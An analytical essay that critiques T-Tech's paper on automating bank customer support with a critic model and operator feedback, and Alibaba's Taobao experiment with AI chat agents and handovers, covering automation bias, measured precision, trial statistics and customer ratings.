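These differences affect what a critic learns. A crude critic could ignore content and give every click a score of 0.87 and every message 0.51. On 100 clicks and 100 messages with T-Tech's acceptance rates, its scores would be calibrated. It would also rank accepted actions above rejected ones in 71% of pairs, counting ties as half, even though it couldn't tell a good message from a bad one.

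T-Tech's critic surely does better than this, since it reads the whole session. But the published precision and recall pool all types of action, so some of its measured skill may come simply from operators rejecting more messages than clicks. Results for messages alone would be much more informative, especially because messages are the main obstacle to more automation.

Differences in taste among operators also limit how high a score can go. If half of them would rewrite a correct but blunt reply, the right score for that reply is 0.5. The software will defer it every time, although sending it would do no harm.

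### Corrections as training data

A correction shows what a competent operator did and implies that the policy's suggestion was worse. The operator's action is usually a sound example, but the rejection study found that the policy's suggestion was often no worse. This difference probably explains why T-Tech's corrections helped with one kind of training and hurt with another.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which never presents the rejected action as a bad example, was the method that helped. T-Tech collected corrections for a week and mixed them with logged examples in different proportions. It tested the results on ordinary cases and on 2,500 cases in which operators had rejected a suggestion.

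| Logged examples | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.10% | 17.60% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67.25% | 22.92% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

With 100,000 logged examples, each increase in corrections improved accuracy on the rejected cases. But corrections must be combined with plenty of ordinary logged examples. With 40,000 corrections, the policy did worse on both tests with 40,000 logged examples than with 100,000.

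In the row with 10,000 corrections, accuracy on ordinary cases is about ten points lower than in the rows with more corrections and the same number of logged examples. There is no obvious reason for fewer corrections to lower accuracy that much, so perhaps that training run went badly. I wouldn't read much into differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table, but the gain of almost 11 points between the first two rows is far too large to be sampling error in the test.

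The test on rejected cases, like the comparison with old logs, counts a sensible alternative as an error. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the operators' style. That is still useful, because operators are more likely to accept suggestions in their own style.

T-Tech also tried preference tuning, which does use the implied verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. Anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant, also specifies whether each response's own probability should go up or down. In T-Tech's pairs, the operator's action was the preferred response and the policy's suggestion was the rejected one.

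Both methods made the policy worse. Its accuracy on production data fell from 76.03% to 69.97% with DPO and to 68.73% with APO.

Borovkov and colleagues give three reasons. The pairs came only from rejections, so training concentrated on difficult cases and drew the policy away from ordinary work. Many pairs reflected taste or caution rather than correctness. The same kinds of pair also recurred often, such as an operator clicking a control when the policy had proposed sending a message. A model can fit many such pairs by clicking more often in general, without learning when a click is right.

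An operator's correction may reflect taste rather than an error. Suppose the policy suggests "Your card will arrive on Tuesday" and the operator adds "Thank you for waiting!" Fine-tuning correctly teaches the policy that the longer message is good. Preference tuning also makes the shorter message less likely relative to the longer one, even though nothing was wrong with the shorter message.

These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them separately. One could remove the pairs that differ only in style, or balance the types of action, and measure how much accuracy recovers. Borovkov and colleagues would rather have operators judge whole sequences of actions, because whether a single step is good can depend on what the policy does next. Copilot logs can't provide such judgments, since each rejection interrupts the policy's plan. To collect them, T-Tech would need an offline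 copy of its BPM system in which the policy could finish its plan.

The critic has to rely on the verdict implied by an operator's acceptance or correction, but random differences in operators' taste do limited damage. They pull scores towards the middle but mostly leave better suggestions ranked above worse ones. Mistakes that operators consistently fail to notice are more dangerous.

### When operators approve mistakes

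The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. If T-Tech's operators have this bias, some of the suggestions they accepted were wrong. The annotators read only rejected suggestions, so they could not count these errors.

The closest evidence from customer support is a randomised trial at Alibaba, studied in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 5,940 of the company's newer support agents, about half of whom had an AI assistant. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore. The researchers later compared the assistant's diagnosis with the issue the agent recorded at the end of the chat.

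The agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial used 40.4% of suggestions with a matching diagnosis and 37.0% of those without one. For the highest-rated agents, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Ni and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents were selective, but the gap is small. The lowest-rated agents were about nine-tenths as likely to use a suggestion without a matching diagnosis as one with it.

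A mismatch is not always an error, because a customer may raise a different problem later in the chat. The comparison can also miss errors. An agent who believes a wrong suggestion may record it as the issue, and it then counts as a match.

Experiments with planted errors measure more clearly how often people catch mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bank's equivalent might be a clearly written message that applies last year's refund policy.

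Since every worker saw suggestions, the experiment can't separate the influence of the AI from the difficulty of the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing wrong advice. The distinction matters less for training a critic than for psychology, because an accepted mistake is a wrong label whether the operator trusted the software too much or didn't know the rule.

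Wrong advice may be especially hard to resist in the cases a system hands over. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of assistance, which showed people the model's outputs, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

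There are reasons to expect less of this at T-Tech. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Other studies with similar participants did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. T-Tech's operators are experts in this sense. They also reject half the messages, often over style, so they must be reading many of them.

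I worry more about clicks and transfers. A 91.7% acceptance rate for transfers could mean that the policy is good at them or that operators barely check them, and the acceptance data can't show which. Copilot mode also makes accepting easier than rejecting, because an operator who rejects a suggestion has to work by hand until the next critical action. Beck and colleagues found that people missed more of the AI's errors when they had to enter the correct value themselves, although overall accuracy didn't fall because they also raised fewer false alarms.

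### How wrong acceptances inflate precision

Suppose the critic gives high scores to 1,000 held-out suggestions, of which 840 are right and 160 are wrong, so the true precision is 84%. Operators accept 798 of the right ones (95%) and reject the other 42 because of taste.

We can use rates from an experiment with students as a stand-in for the share of wrong suggestions that bank operators accept. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a written proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, compared with 41% for those who also had to write a reason for each decision. Bank operators may do better or worse than either group, so these rates only illustrate the arithmetic.

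| Wrong suggestions that operators accept | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 798 | 0 | 79.8% | 84% |
| 41% | 798 | 66 | 86.4% | 84% |
| 65% | 798 | 104 | 90.2% | 84% |

With the 65% rate, the bank would conclude that it had met its target of 0.9 and switch on automation. The software would then get 16 in every 100 of these actions wrong, while the bank had agreed to 10.

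In general, if $p$ is the true precision, $s$ the share of right suggestions that operators accept and $f$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{measured precision} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

The measured figure falls when operators reject suggestions over taste and rises when they accept wrong ones. In the example, the two effects cancel out if operators accept about 26% of wrong suggestions. A bank can't assume that the effects cancel out, and they may do so for clicks but not for messages.

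Wrong acceptances also make the measure less sensitive. When true precision changes by one point, measured precision changes by only $s - f$ points, which is 0.3 if operators accept 95% of right suggestions and 65% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a change in procedures cut true precision from 84% to 74%, measured precision would fall only from 90.2% to 87.2%. An engineer watching a rolling estimate could easily mistake that three-point drop for noise.

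Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this if operators keep missing the same kinds of mistake. The critic learns to give those mistakes high scores, and the scores look accurate on held-out data because those verdicts also come from operators who miss the same mistakes.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of inflation directly. Online workers labeled themes in conversations about health and vaccination, and the majority vote of five workers counted as the correct answer. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when judged against workers who hadn't seen its suggestions, and 0.79 when judged against workers who had. The task was subjective, so the effect on decisions about whether to transfer a chat is probably smaller. But the inflation persisted even with five people voting, and each of T-Tech's copilot verdicts comes from one person,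 the operator handling the chat.

### Getting better labels

Borovkov and colleagues propose graded labels in place of a plain accept or reject. An operator could mark a suggestion as acceptable, acceptable with minor edits, incorrect, missing a check, or following the wrong procedure. The critic could then treat a softened message as a success, and the software might send more messages without making more mistakes.

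T-Tech could get some of this information without asking operators for anything. Its sorting rules already pick out the 766 cases in which the operator edited or softened a message. Software could also check whether an operator who rejected a message went on to send nearly the same one a few steps later. Neither check would be perfect, because a small edit, such as changing "not" to "now", can reverse a message's meaning.

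Borovkov and colleagues also suggest reason codes, which would have operators choose a standard explanation when they reject a suggestion. The student experiment supports asking for reasons, which cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without reducing acceptance of sound ones. Acceptance of sound suggestions went from 81% to 86%, a difference that could be chance. But many of the reasons were shallow, and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

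In that experiment, students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. If a bank asks for a code only when an operator rejects something, it adds work to rejecting, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that operators would then let more errors through. But asking about both is slow. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time for eight decisions was about 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without. Choosing a code is faster than writing a sentence but may prompt less thought. Asking about a random sample of decisions would limit the extra time.

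Training could reduce differences in taste between operators, and Borovkov and colleagues recommend guidance on when to accept a suggestion and how to handle small changes. But training might also lead operators to accept more suggestions of every kind, including wrong ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Training should therefore include practice on suggestions that look good but are wrong, as well as advice against correcting minor wording.

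None of these measures shows how many mistakes operators still accept. To estimate that, a bank needs a second reviewer who doesn't know what the operator decided. Ideally the reviewer also wouldn't know whether the policy or a person chose the action, so T-Tech could mix the policy's suggestions with actions chosen by operators. Asking the reviewer to choose the next action from scratch would work less well, because two good operators often choose different steps.

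The sample must include accepted suggestions. In the example with the 65% rate, 104 of the 902 accepted suggestions are wrong, or 11.5%. Reviewing 300 of them would reveal about 35 mistakes and give an estimate of the error rate to within four percentage points. Reviewing some of the 98 rejected suggestions would show that about 43% were correct, and combining the two results would bring the estimate back to the true 84%. Reviewers can also miss mistakes, particularly ones that depend on an obscure rule, so they need time to look up the rules.

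T-Tech's quality department could do this. It already scores whole chats blind, with several evaluators scoring the same chat to check how well they agree. Applying the same method to single suggestions from copilot mode would measure false acceptances before the critic learns from them.

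## T-Tech's live trials: automation rate, operator time and quality

T-Tech ran three live trials to test whether a critic trained on imperfect verdicts could still work well enough in practice. In each trial, the automated system saved operators a lot of time. T-Tech found no statistically significant change in support quality, but this is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same than it may seem.

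The trials randomly assigned customers to two groups, so both experienced the same seasonal changes and marketing campaigns. The same pool of operators handled the cases handed over from both groups. Borovkov and colleagues also found no material differences in the groups' traffic, escalation rates or operator time before each trial.

The main outcome was operator active time, the average time operators actively spend per customer. Sessions the software finishes alone count as zero.

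| Automated system compared with | Customers per group | Days | Operator time without it | Operator time with it | Published change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators working without AI | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | −39% (−42% to −35%) |
| A scripted chatbot plus operators | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | −16% (−20% to −12%) |
| The same system with an operator confirming every closing | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | −25% (−28% to −23%) |

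The scripted chatbot guides customers through prepared answers to common questions. It hands the chat to an operator if the customer asks for one or presses a button to report that the issue is unresolved. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that already has such a bot. Per 10,000 customers, the new system saved about 245 hours of operator time compared with operators alone, but only about 55 compared with the bot.

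The automated system's average time ranged from 105 to 150 seconds across the trials, so the traffic must have differed a lot between them, and times in different rows can't be compared. For example, the 17% difference between 227 seconds in the first row and 188 in the last doesn't measure how much time the system with mandatory confirmation saves compared with operators alone.

The paper's abstract describes the 39% as a reduction in "average handling time", which often means the whole length of a contact, but the trials measured only the operator's part. A customer's chat could have become longer even if the operator spent less time on it, and the paper doesn't report how long customers spent in chats or waiting for replies.

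### A 20% fall printed as 25%

In the last row, the fall from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds is 20%, but the paper reports 25%, with an interval that excludes 20%.

The most likely explanation is that someone divided the difference by the new average instead of the old one, since 37.53 ÷ 150.13 is 25.0%. If the interval has the same error, the correct one is about 19% to 22%. The saving is clear with either average, but the other two rows use the old one, so 20% is the figure to compare with them.

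### What counts as automated

The paper's best-known result is that the system fully automated 45% of sessions in automation mode. The share of all T-Tech's support sessions is presumably lower, because some are still in copilot mode.

A session counts as automated if it ends without an operator intervening. This includes sessions that time out while the software is waiting for the customer to reply. If the customer writes later, a new session begins.

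Suppose the software asks for a contract number and the customer goes to look for it. The customer comes back after the time limit, and the software hands the case to an operator, who solves the problem. Under T-Tech's definition, this counts as two sessions, one of them automated, even though the software did not solve the problem.

Many customers who stop replying have got their answer, so excluding all of these sessions would undercount successful automation. But others have given up. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty of telling whether customers who leave a chat without notice were served. T-Tech doesn't publish the time limit or the share of automated sessions that ended because the customer stopped replying, so the 45% could include few or many abandoned chats.

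Operator time per customer is a more reliable measure. In the example, it includes the operator's work in the second session if the customer returns before the trial ends.

The 45% also needs a baseline. The scripted bot finishes some chats by itself too, and unless we know its rate under the same definition, we can't tell how much of the 45% is new.

### Why the remaining sessions took longer

Operator time averaged 139 seconds per session in the first trial. If 45% of sessions took no operator time, the other 55% must have averaged about 253 seconds (139.15 ÷ 0.55), which is 11% more than the 227 seconds sessions took when operators worked alone. If they had taken 227 seconds, the overall average would have been 125 seconds.

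This is only approximate, because T-Tech measured time per customer and automation per session. If customers in both groups opened the same number of sessions on average, the 11% gap would still hold. But the time limit may split some conversations into two sessions. If customers in the automated group opened 11% more sessions than those in the other group, the gap would disappear.

The cases left to operators are probably harder, which could explain the gap even if the system didn't slow operators down. If the whole saving of 88 seconds per customer came from the automated 45%, those sessions would have taken operators 196 seconds each, or 14% less than average. That difference alone would be enough to explain the 253 seconds.

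If the automated cases were even easier, the system must also have helped operators with the remaining cases. For example, if operators would have taken 150 seconds on each automated case, they would have taken about 291 seconds on each of the others without the system, so 253 seconds would be a 13% reduction.

On the other hand, taking over a chat adds work, because the operator has to read what the software has already done and may have to undo some of it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that handed-over chats at Alibaba lasted 9.5% to 40.8% longer than similar chats handled entirely by people, depending on what triggered the handover. Those figures cover the whole chat, including the software's part, so they don't measure operators' extra work directly. Both explanations are probably true to some extent at T-Tech. To separate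 them, T-Tech would need to know how much operator time the automated cases would have taken, which it could estimate from similar cases in the human-only group.

The same arithmetic suggests that operators did more than click "approve" at the final confirmations in the third trial. If the 45% rate held there too, and the whole saving came from sessions that no longer needed an operator, each of those sessions had taken about 83 seconds of an operator's time (37.53 ÷ 0.45). Operators were probably reading the chats, and sometimes correcting mistakes or finishing missed work. Nobody does this once the software closes chats by itself, so a loss of quality would be most worrying in the third trial.

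### How T-Tech measured quality

T-Tech's quality department scored a random sample of chats from 0 to 100, using the form it already used for its employees. Evaluators recorded whether the customer's issue was resolved, then deducted points for specific faults according to their severity. The form distinguishes misinformation with critical consequences from misinformation without them. Other faults include ignoring a direct question, entering incorrect data and closing the chat at the wrong time.

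The paper calls the score "resolution correctness", but the score also covers manners and sales. Evaluators can deduct points for dry phrasing, for not greeting the customer or for failing to make a standard offer. Software that greets every customer politely could lose fewer points on manners, which would offset some of the points it loses for wrong answers, and the average score wouldn't show this. The paper doesn't give the deduction for each fault, so readers can't judge how likely this is.

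T-Tech had twelve blinded evaluators each score 100 chats per day, with three people independently scoring each of 400 chats. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, was about 0.8. This means roughly 80% of the variation in scores came from real differences between chats, and the rest came from the evaluators.

The plan was to sample 400 chats per "slice" each day, which gives a daily average accurate to about ±3 points if scores have a standard deviation of 30. A comparison between two groups is less precise, because both averages are uncertain. If each group was its own slice, the margin for the difference was about ±4.2 points for one day, ±1.6 for a week and ±0.7 for the 32-day trial. (The paper uses "slice" for issue clusters too, so the samples per group may have been different.)

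With samples of this size, a week-long trial would almost certainly have detected a five-point drop in the average score, but it could easily have missed a rare but serious problem. Suppose automation gave seriously wrong information in an extra 1% of chats, and each of those chats scored 0 instead of 100. The average would fall by one point, and a week's sample would miss a drop of that size about three times out of four. In the first trial, the wrong information would have affected about 155 customers, assuming one chat each.

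Operators also handled more than half of the sessions in the automated group, which dilutes any difference in quality between the groups. If quality fell by three points only in the sessions that the software finished alone, the group's average would fall by 1.35 points. Comparing those sessions with all human-only sessions would also be unfair, because the software handles the easier cases.

### No significant difference is not equal quality

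Borovkov and colleagues report no significant change in quality in any of the trials. They conclude in the abstract that automation saved time "without degrading support quality level", but the lack of a significant change doesn't show that quality didn't fall.

In a standard significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Failing to reject it can mean that the groups are equal or that the data are too noisy to show a difference. Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that even in a large study, one can always argue that a real difference went undetected.

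Suppose the automated group in a week-long trial scores 0.2 points lower for quality, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 1.4 higher. This difference is "not significant" because the interval includes zero. The same would be true if the group scored 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 3.0 lower to 0.2 higher. But if the bank can tolerate a drop of up to two points, only the first result shows that quality is good enough, because the second interval includes drops of up to three points.

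This kind of test is called a non-inferiority test, and the largest tolerable drop is its margin. The researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they could pick one that the result satisfies. An equivalence test is stricter because the whole interval must lie within the margin in both directions. T-Tech only needs non-inferiority, because an improvement in quality would be acceptable.

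Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends this for computing papers that promise the same performance at a lower cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, counts a method as more efficient only if its results are non-inferior and it uses less of at least one resource. For comparisons of accuracy, the audit set the non-inferiority margin at two percentage points in advance. By this definition, T-Tech has shown that its system uses less operator time but not that its quality is non-inferior.

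T-Tech publishes neither the quality scores nor a margin, so readers can't run the test themselves, though the samples may well be large enough to settle the question. Each group's average score and the interval for the difference would fit in one more column of the results table.

Companies can include such a test in their ordinary trials. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify separates success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. For T-Tech, operator time would be the success metric and the quality score would be a guardrail.

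Schultzberg and colleagues show that when every guardrail must pass, a test needs larger samples but not a stricter significance level. A harmless change with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent guardrails has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

Axelsson warns that small losses can add up when each new treatment is tested only against the previous one. T-Tech retrains its models regularly. If four successive versions each lost 1.5 points, each would be within a two-point margin, but the total loss would be six points. Keeping a small group of customers with human operators for comparison would reveal the cumulative loss.

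### Missing customer outcomes and short trials

T-Tech monitors customer satisfaction and repeat contacts but doesn't report either for the trials. Evaluators can judge whether an answer follows the bank's procedures, but customers know whether it solved their problem and how they felt about the service. Satisfaction and repeat contacts can also diverge, as in Alibaba's experiment, where customers gave lower ratings to the chats eligible for automation but repeat contacts showed no detectable change.

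Repeat contacts also affect the time savings. At Alibaba, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Two of T-Tech's three trials lasted only a week, so a customer who wrote on the last day had almost no time to write again before the trial ended. If automation leaves more problems unsolved, operators will spend some of the time it appears to save after the trial ends. This is less of a problem for the 32-day trial, but that trial compared the system with the bot, not with operators alone.

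Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from one company's proprietary data, which makes them hard to reproduce, and that they haven't tested the approach where procedures are less standardised or screens less structured. They also write that T-Tech deliberately restricts automation to low-risk actions, so the time savings don't show what would happen if the software handled riskier steps by itself. They don't list the short length of the trials as a limitation.

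## Alibaba's field experiment: faster chats, lower ratings and the timing of hand-over

An experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, measured quality mainly by customer ratings and repeat contacts, which T-Tech left out of its trial results. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 support chats from August 2024. Alibaba chose at random which operators got an AI agent. From the 15th to the 31st, 302 operators supervised the agent while it talked to some of their customers, and 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The chats the AI could take became shorter, and customers rated them lower.

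### Two filters

Taobao's operators are remote gig workers who follow decision trees for common problems. The AI agent ran on a large language model and followed the same procedures.

Software first classified a chat as AI-eligible if it raised a standard issue that the AI could resolve by following a procedure. Only 39,432 chats, or 5.8% of the sample, qualified. Most of the chats the AI took were about payments or promotions, such as a coupon that didn't work. Operators handled all other chats from start to finish.

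The second filter worked during the chat. One monitoring program checked for requests beyond what the AI could do, which triggered a technical handover. Another checked for frustration or doubts about who was answering, which triggered an emotional handover. The supervising operator could also follow the chat on a separate screen and take over before either program triggered a handover.

Alibaba's monitors worked from what the customer wrote, so the frustration alarm could go off only after something had upset the customer. T-Tech's critic, by contrast, scores an action before it reaches the customer.

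Operators took over from the AI in 65% of its chats, so the AI finished only about 2% of all chats by itself. This deployment was far more cautious than T-Tech's.

### Results for the two kinds of chat

Alibaba's software labelled eligible chats in both groups, including those that operators handled without the AI. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare eligible chats between the groups, which avoids a problem with T-Tech's figures, where the sessions that the software finishes are easier than the rest. They calculated how much each group's daily averages changed after Alibaba introduced the AI, then took the difference between the two changes.

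| Outcome | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |

These durations cover the whole chat, not just the operator's time, so they can't confirm or contradict T-Tech's savings.

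The AI may well have left a few more problems unsolved, although the change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant when measured with daily averages. For AI-eligible chats, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5.2. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with hourly averages, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

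The fall in ratings is much clearer. Its interval runs from 0.19 to 0.64 points, and the estimated fall of 0.412 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings.

The average rating across all chats did not fall only because so few chats were eligible. Weighting the two effects by their shares of chats gives 0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412, or about +0.06, close to the measured +0.055. If both effects stayed the same, the AI would lower the average rating once more than about 18% of chats were eligible. The effects would probably change, though, because an AI handling more chats would also free more of the operators' time.

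### Why ratings rose in chats the AI never touched

Taobao operators have about three chats open at once, and this number didn't change when the AI was introduced. But while the AI was answering one customer, the operator could concentrate on the others. Operators with the AI switched away from each of their own chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away from it, out of an average of 213 seconds.

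The size of this change is plausible. Operators spend an average of 248 seconds actively working on each chat. If the AI saved all that time in the 2% of chats it finished alone, operators would have about five more seconds for each chat outside its scope. Partial savings in the other AI chats could account for the rest.

Six seconds alone is a less plausible explanation for the 0.091-point rise in ratings. The hourly analysis gives a smaller but still statistically significant rise of 0.058. The earlier Taobao trial, in which operators received AI drafts, provides some support for the attention explanation. Ni and colleagues found that using the drafts led the operators with the highest previous ratings to spend more time away from a chat in its later stages and to reply more slowly. Those operators' ratings fell and more of their customers came back, although average ratings across all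 operators rose.

Pay may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues report that operators could earn a quality bonus on chats outside the AI's remit but were paid only by volume for AI-eligible ones, which gave them a financial reason to spend any spare moment on chats the AI couldn't take. The paper's wording suggests that Alibaba paid both groups this way. If so, pay alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but it could have affected where operators put the attention that the AI freed.

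### Four ways an AI chat could end

Wang and colleagues also compared chats by whether a handover happened and what caused it. Random assignment doesn't help with this comparison, because nobody knows which of the human-only chats would have led to an emotional handover if the AI had taken them. So they paired each AI chat with a similar human-only chat, matching on the type of issue, the customer's history, the operator's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, which a language model had scored.

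| How the AI chat ended | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional handover | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Operator took over before an alarm | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

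(Wang and colleagues print changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. That makes little difference for small changes, but their −64.6% for chats without a handover is really −48%, and their +40.8% for emotional handovers is really +50%.)

Technical handovers, in which an operator took over because the AI couldn't do what the customer asked, added time but didn't reduce quality, at least on these measures. Ratings were about the same as if the operator had been there from the start.

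Emotional handovers had the worst results on every measure. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who co-wrote the study, calls their failure its key finding. But they account for less than a fifth of the estimated fall in ratings, while chats that the AI finished alone account for two-thirds. The estimate multiplies each type of chat's effect on ratings by its share of chats, which gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison.

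### How far to trust the comparison

Matching can make two chats alike at the start, but it can't account for how they would have developed. Some customers who became angry with the AI would have become angry with a person too, for example because the rules didn't allow a refund. Everyone in the emotional-handover group became frustrated or suspicious, while many of their matches in the human-only group stayed calm. Part of the 0.928-point fall is therefore probably due to the kind of chat rather than the AI.

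For chats without a handover, the bias is in the opposite direction. This group excludes the customers whose frustration set off the alarm, while the matched human-only chats include customers who got angry with their operator. Ratings still fell by 0.858 points even though this comparison favours the AI, so this result is the more convincing of the two.

Another weakness of the ratings is that customers rated only 17% of chats. Overall response rates were similar in the two groups of operators, but the AI handled too small a share of chats for a different response rate in those chats to show up in the totals. In the matched sample for emotional handovers, customers rated 23% of chats, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three samples. If customers in the human-only half rated at the usual 17%, about 30% of those in the AI half must have left a rating. Upset customers seem more likely to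 leave one, so the average customer after an emotional handover may have been less unhappy than the ratings suggest.

### Why late rescues did worst

Emotional handovers mostly happened late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical handovers and operators' own interventions came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed. Customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional handover, but only three or four before the other kinds. These estimates are based on the averages Wang and colleagues report for the number of exchanges after operators took over and their share of the chat.

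Operators also seem to have tried less hard after an emotional handover. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model used to score the chats rated operators as proactive in 44% of emotional handovers and about 57% of the others. Operators also scored lower after emotional handovers for seeking information and offering solutions, though not for empathy.

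Wang and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as an explanation, meaning that people give up when their actions don't seem to matter. An operator who thinks a customer is already lost may do the minimum. Payment by volume would encourage this, since operators would earn less from an hour of calming angry customers than from an hour of quick chats.

The evidence for helplessness is indirect, however. After seven exchanges, the customer may already have supplied most of the relevant information, leaving the operator with fewer questions to ask. Wang and colleagues also count the operators' smaller share of the exchanges in these chats as a sign of low effort, but any late handover would reduce that share even if the operator worked hard. The lower scores for offering solutions are harder to explain by late handover alone. Asking operators why they held back would help test the helplessness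 explanation, as would comparing operators who had different pay schemes.

The best evidence for acting early comes from the chats in which operators stepped in before an alarm. Repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points in these chats and rose by 6.0 points after emotional handovers, a gap too large to be due to chance. The gap in ratings, 0.524 against 0.928, could be due to chance, because each figure is based on fewer than 450 rated chats. Operators also chose which chats to enter, and may have picked those they thought they could save.

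Alibaba could test timing directly by making the frustration alarm more sensitive in a random half of the AI's chats. Fewer customers would get angry, but operators would have to take over more chats, including more that would have gone fine without them. Setting the alarm's sensitivity is therefore similar to choosing τ.

China now recommends alarms of this kind. Under a voluntary national standard in force since 1 September 2026, companies should automatically hand a chat to a person when the AI has failed a set number of times or detects negative emotion, according to 法治日报's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Alibaba's system had an emotion alarm in 2024, but it usually went off late. Counting failures looks more promising, because an AI can fail twice before the customer gets angry.

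Under the standard, companies should also hand over when a customer asks for a person, which Wang and colleagues don't treat as a separate kind of handover. Some companies deliberately make it hard to reach a person. Beijing Review's *The AI service paradox* (2026) describes a customer returning a purchase who spent more than an hour getting past a chatbot, a barely visible transfer button and an agent repeating scripted phrases. Once she reached a person by phone, they settled the matter in a few sentences.

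### Lower ratings without more repeat contacts

Chats that the AI finished alone took about half as long as chats with a person, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem. Yet customers rated the AI's chats 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's communication style, since it seems to have solved the problem about as often as a person did.

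In the trial with AI drafts, Ni and colleagues found that ratings rose while repeat contacts within three days didn't change significantly. This supports the idea that ratings and repeat contacts measure different things. In both experiments, the way customers received help changed their ratings more than it changed whether they needed to come back.

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) gives laboratory evidence that an AI's style can lower satisfaction. In one study, 386 participants read a dialogue in which an AI either did or didn't engage in relational talk (sociable conversation beyond the task). Average satisfaction was 4.91 with relational talk and 5.79 without it. The participants were judging a script and had no problem of their own to solve, but the result is a reason not to assume that a chattier AI would have earned better ratings on Taobao.

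The lower ratings could have causes other than style. Taobao customers normally go through a simpler chatbot before they reach an operator, so some may have been annoyed to be talking to software again. Others may have received a correct but unwelcome answer and felt that a person would have made an exception.

Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure of whether the AI solved the problem. A customer who gives up, returns the product or shops elsewhere doesn't contact support again. Li Ning, a management professor at Tsinghua University quoted in Beijing Review, calls the savings from AI customer service "false efficiency" when companies only postpone problems, which come back as complaints and returns. A seven-day count of contacts about the same issue would miss much of this. Alibaba could check by comparing returns and later purchases in the two groups.

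### Would a better AI raise ratings?

The AI in the experiment dates from 2024, and newer systems can resolve more problems. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2026) describes OlaMind, a model that learned from expert operators' conversations. In live tests, it improved issue resolution by an average of 23.67% over the existing system and reduced transfers to humans by 6.6%.

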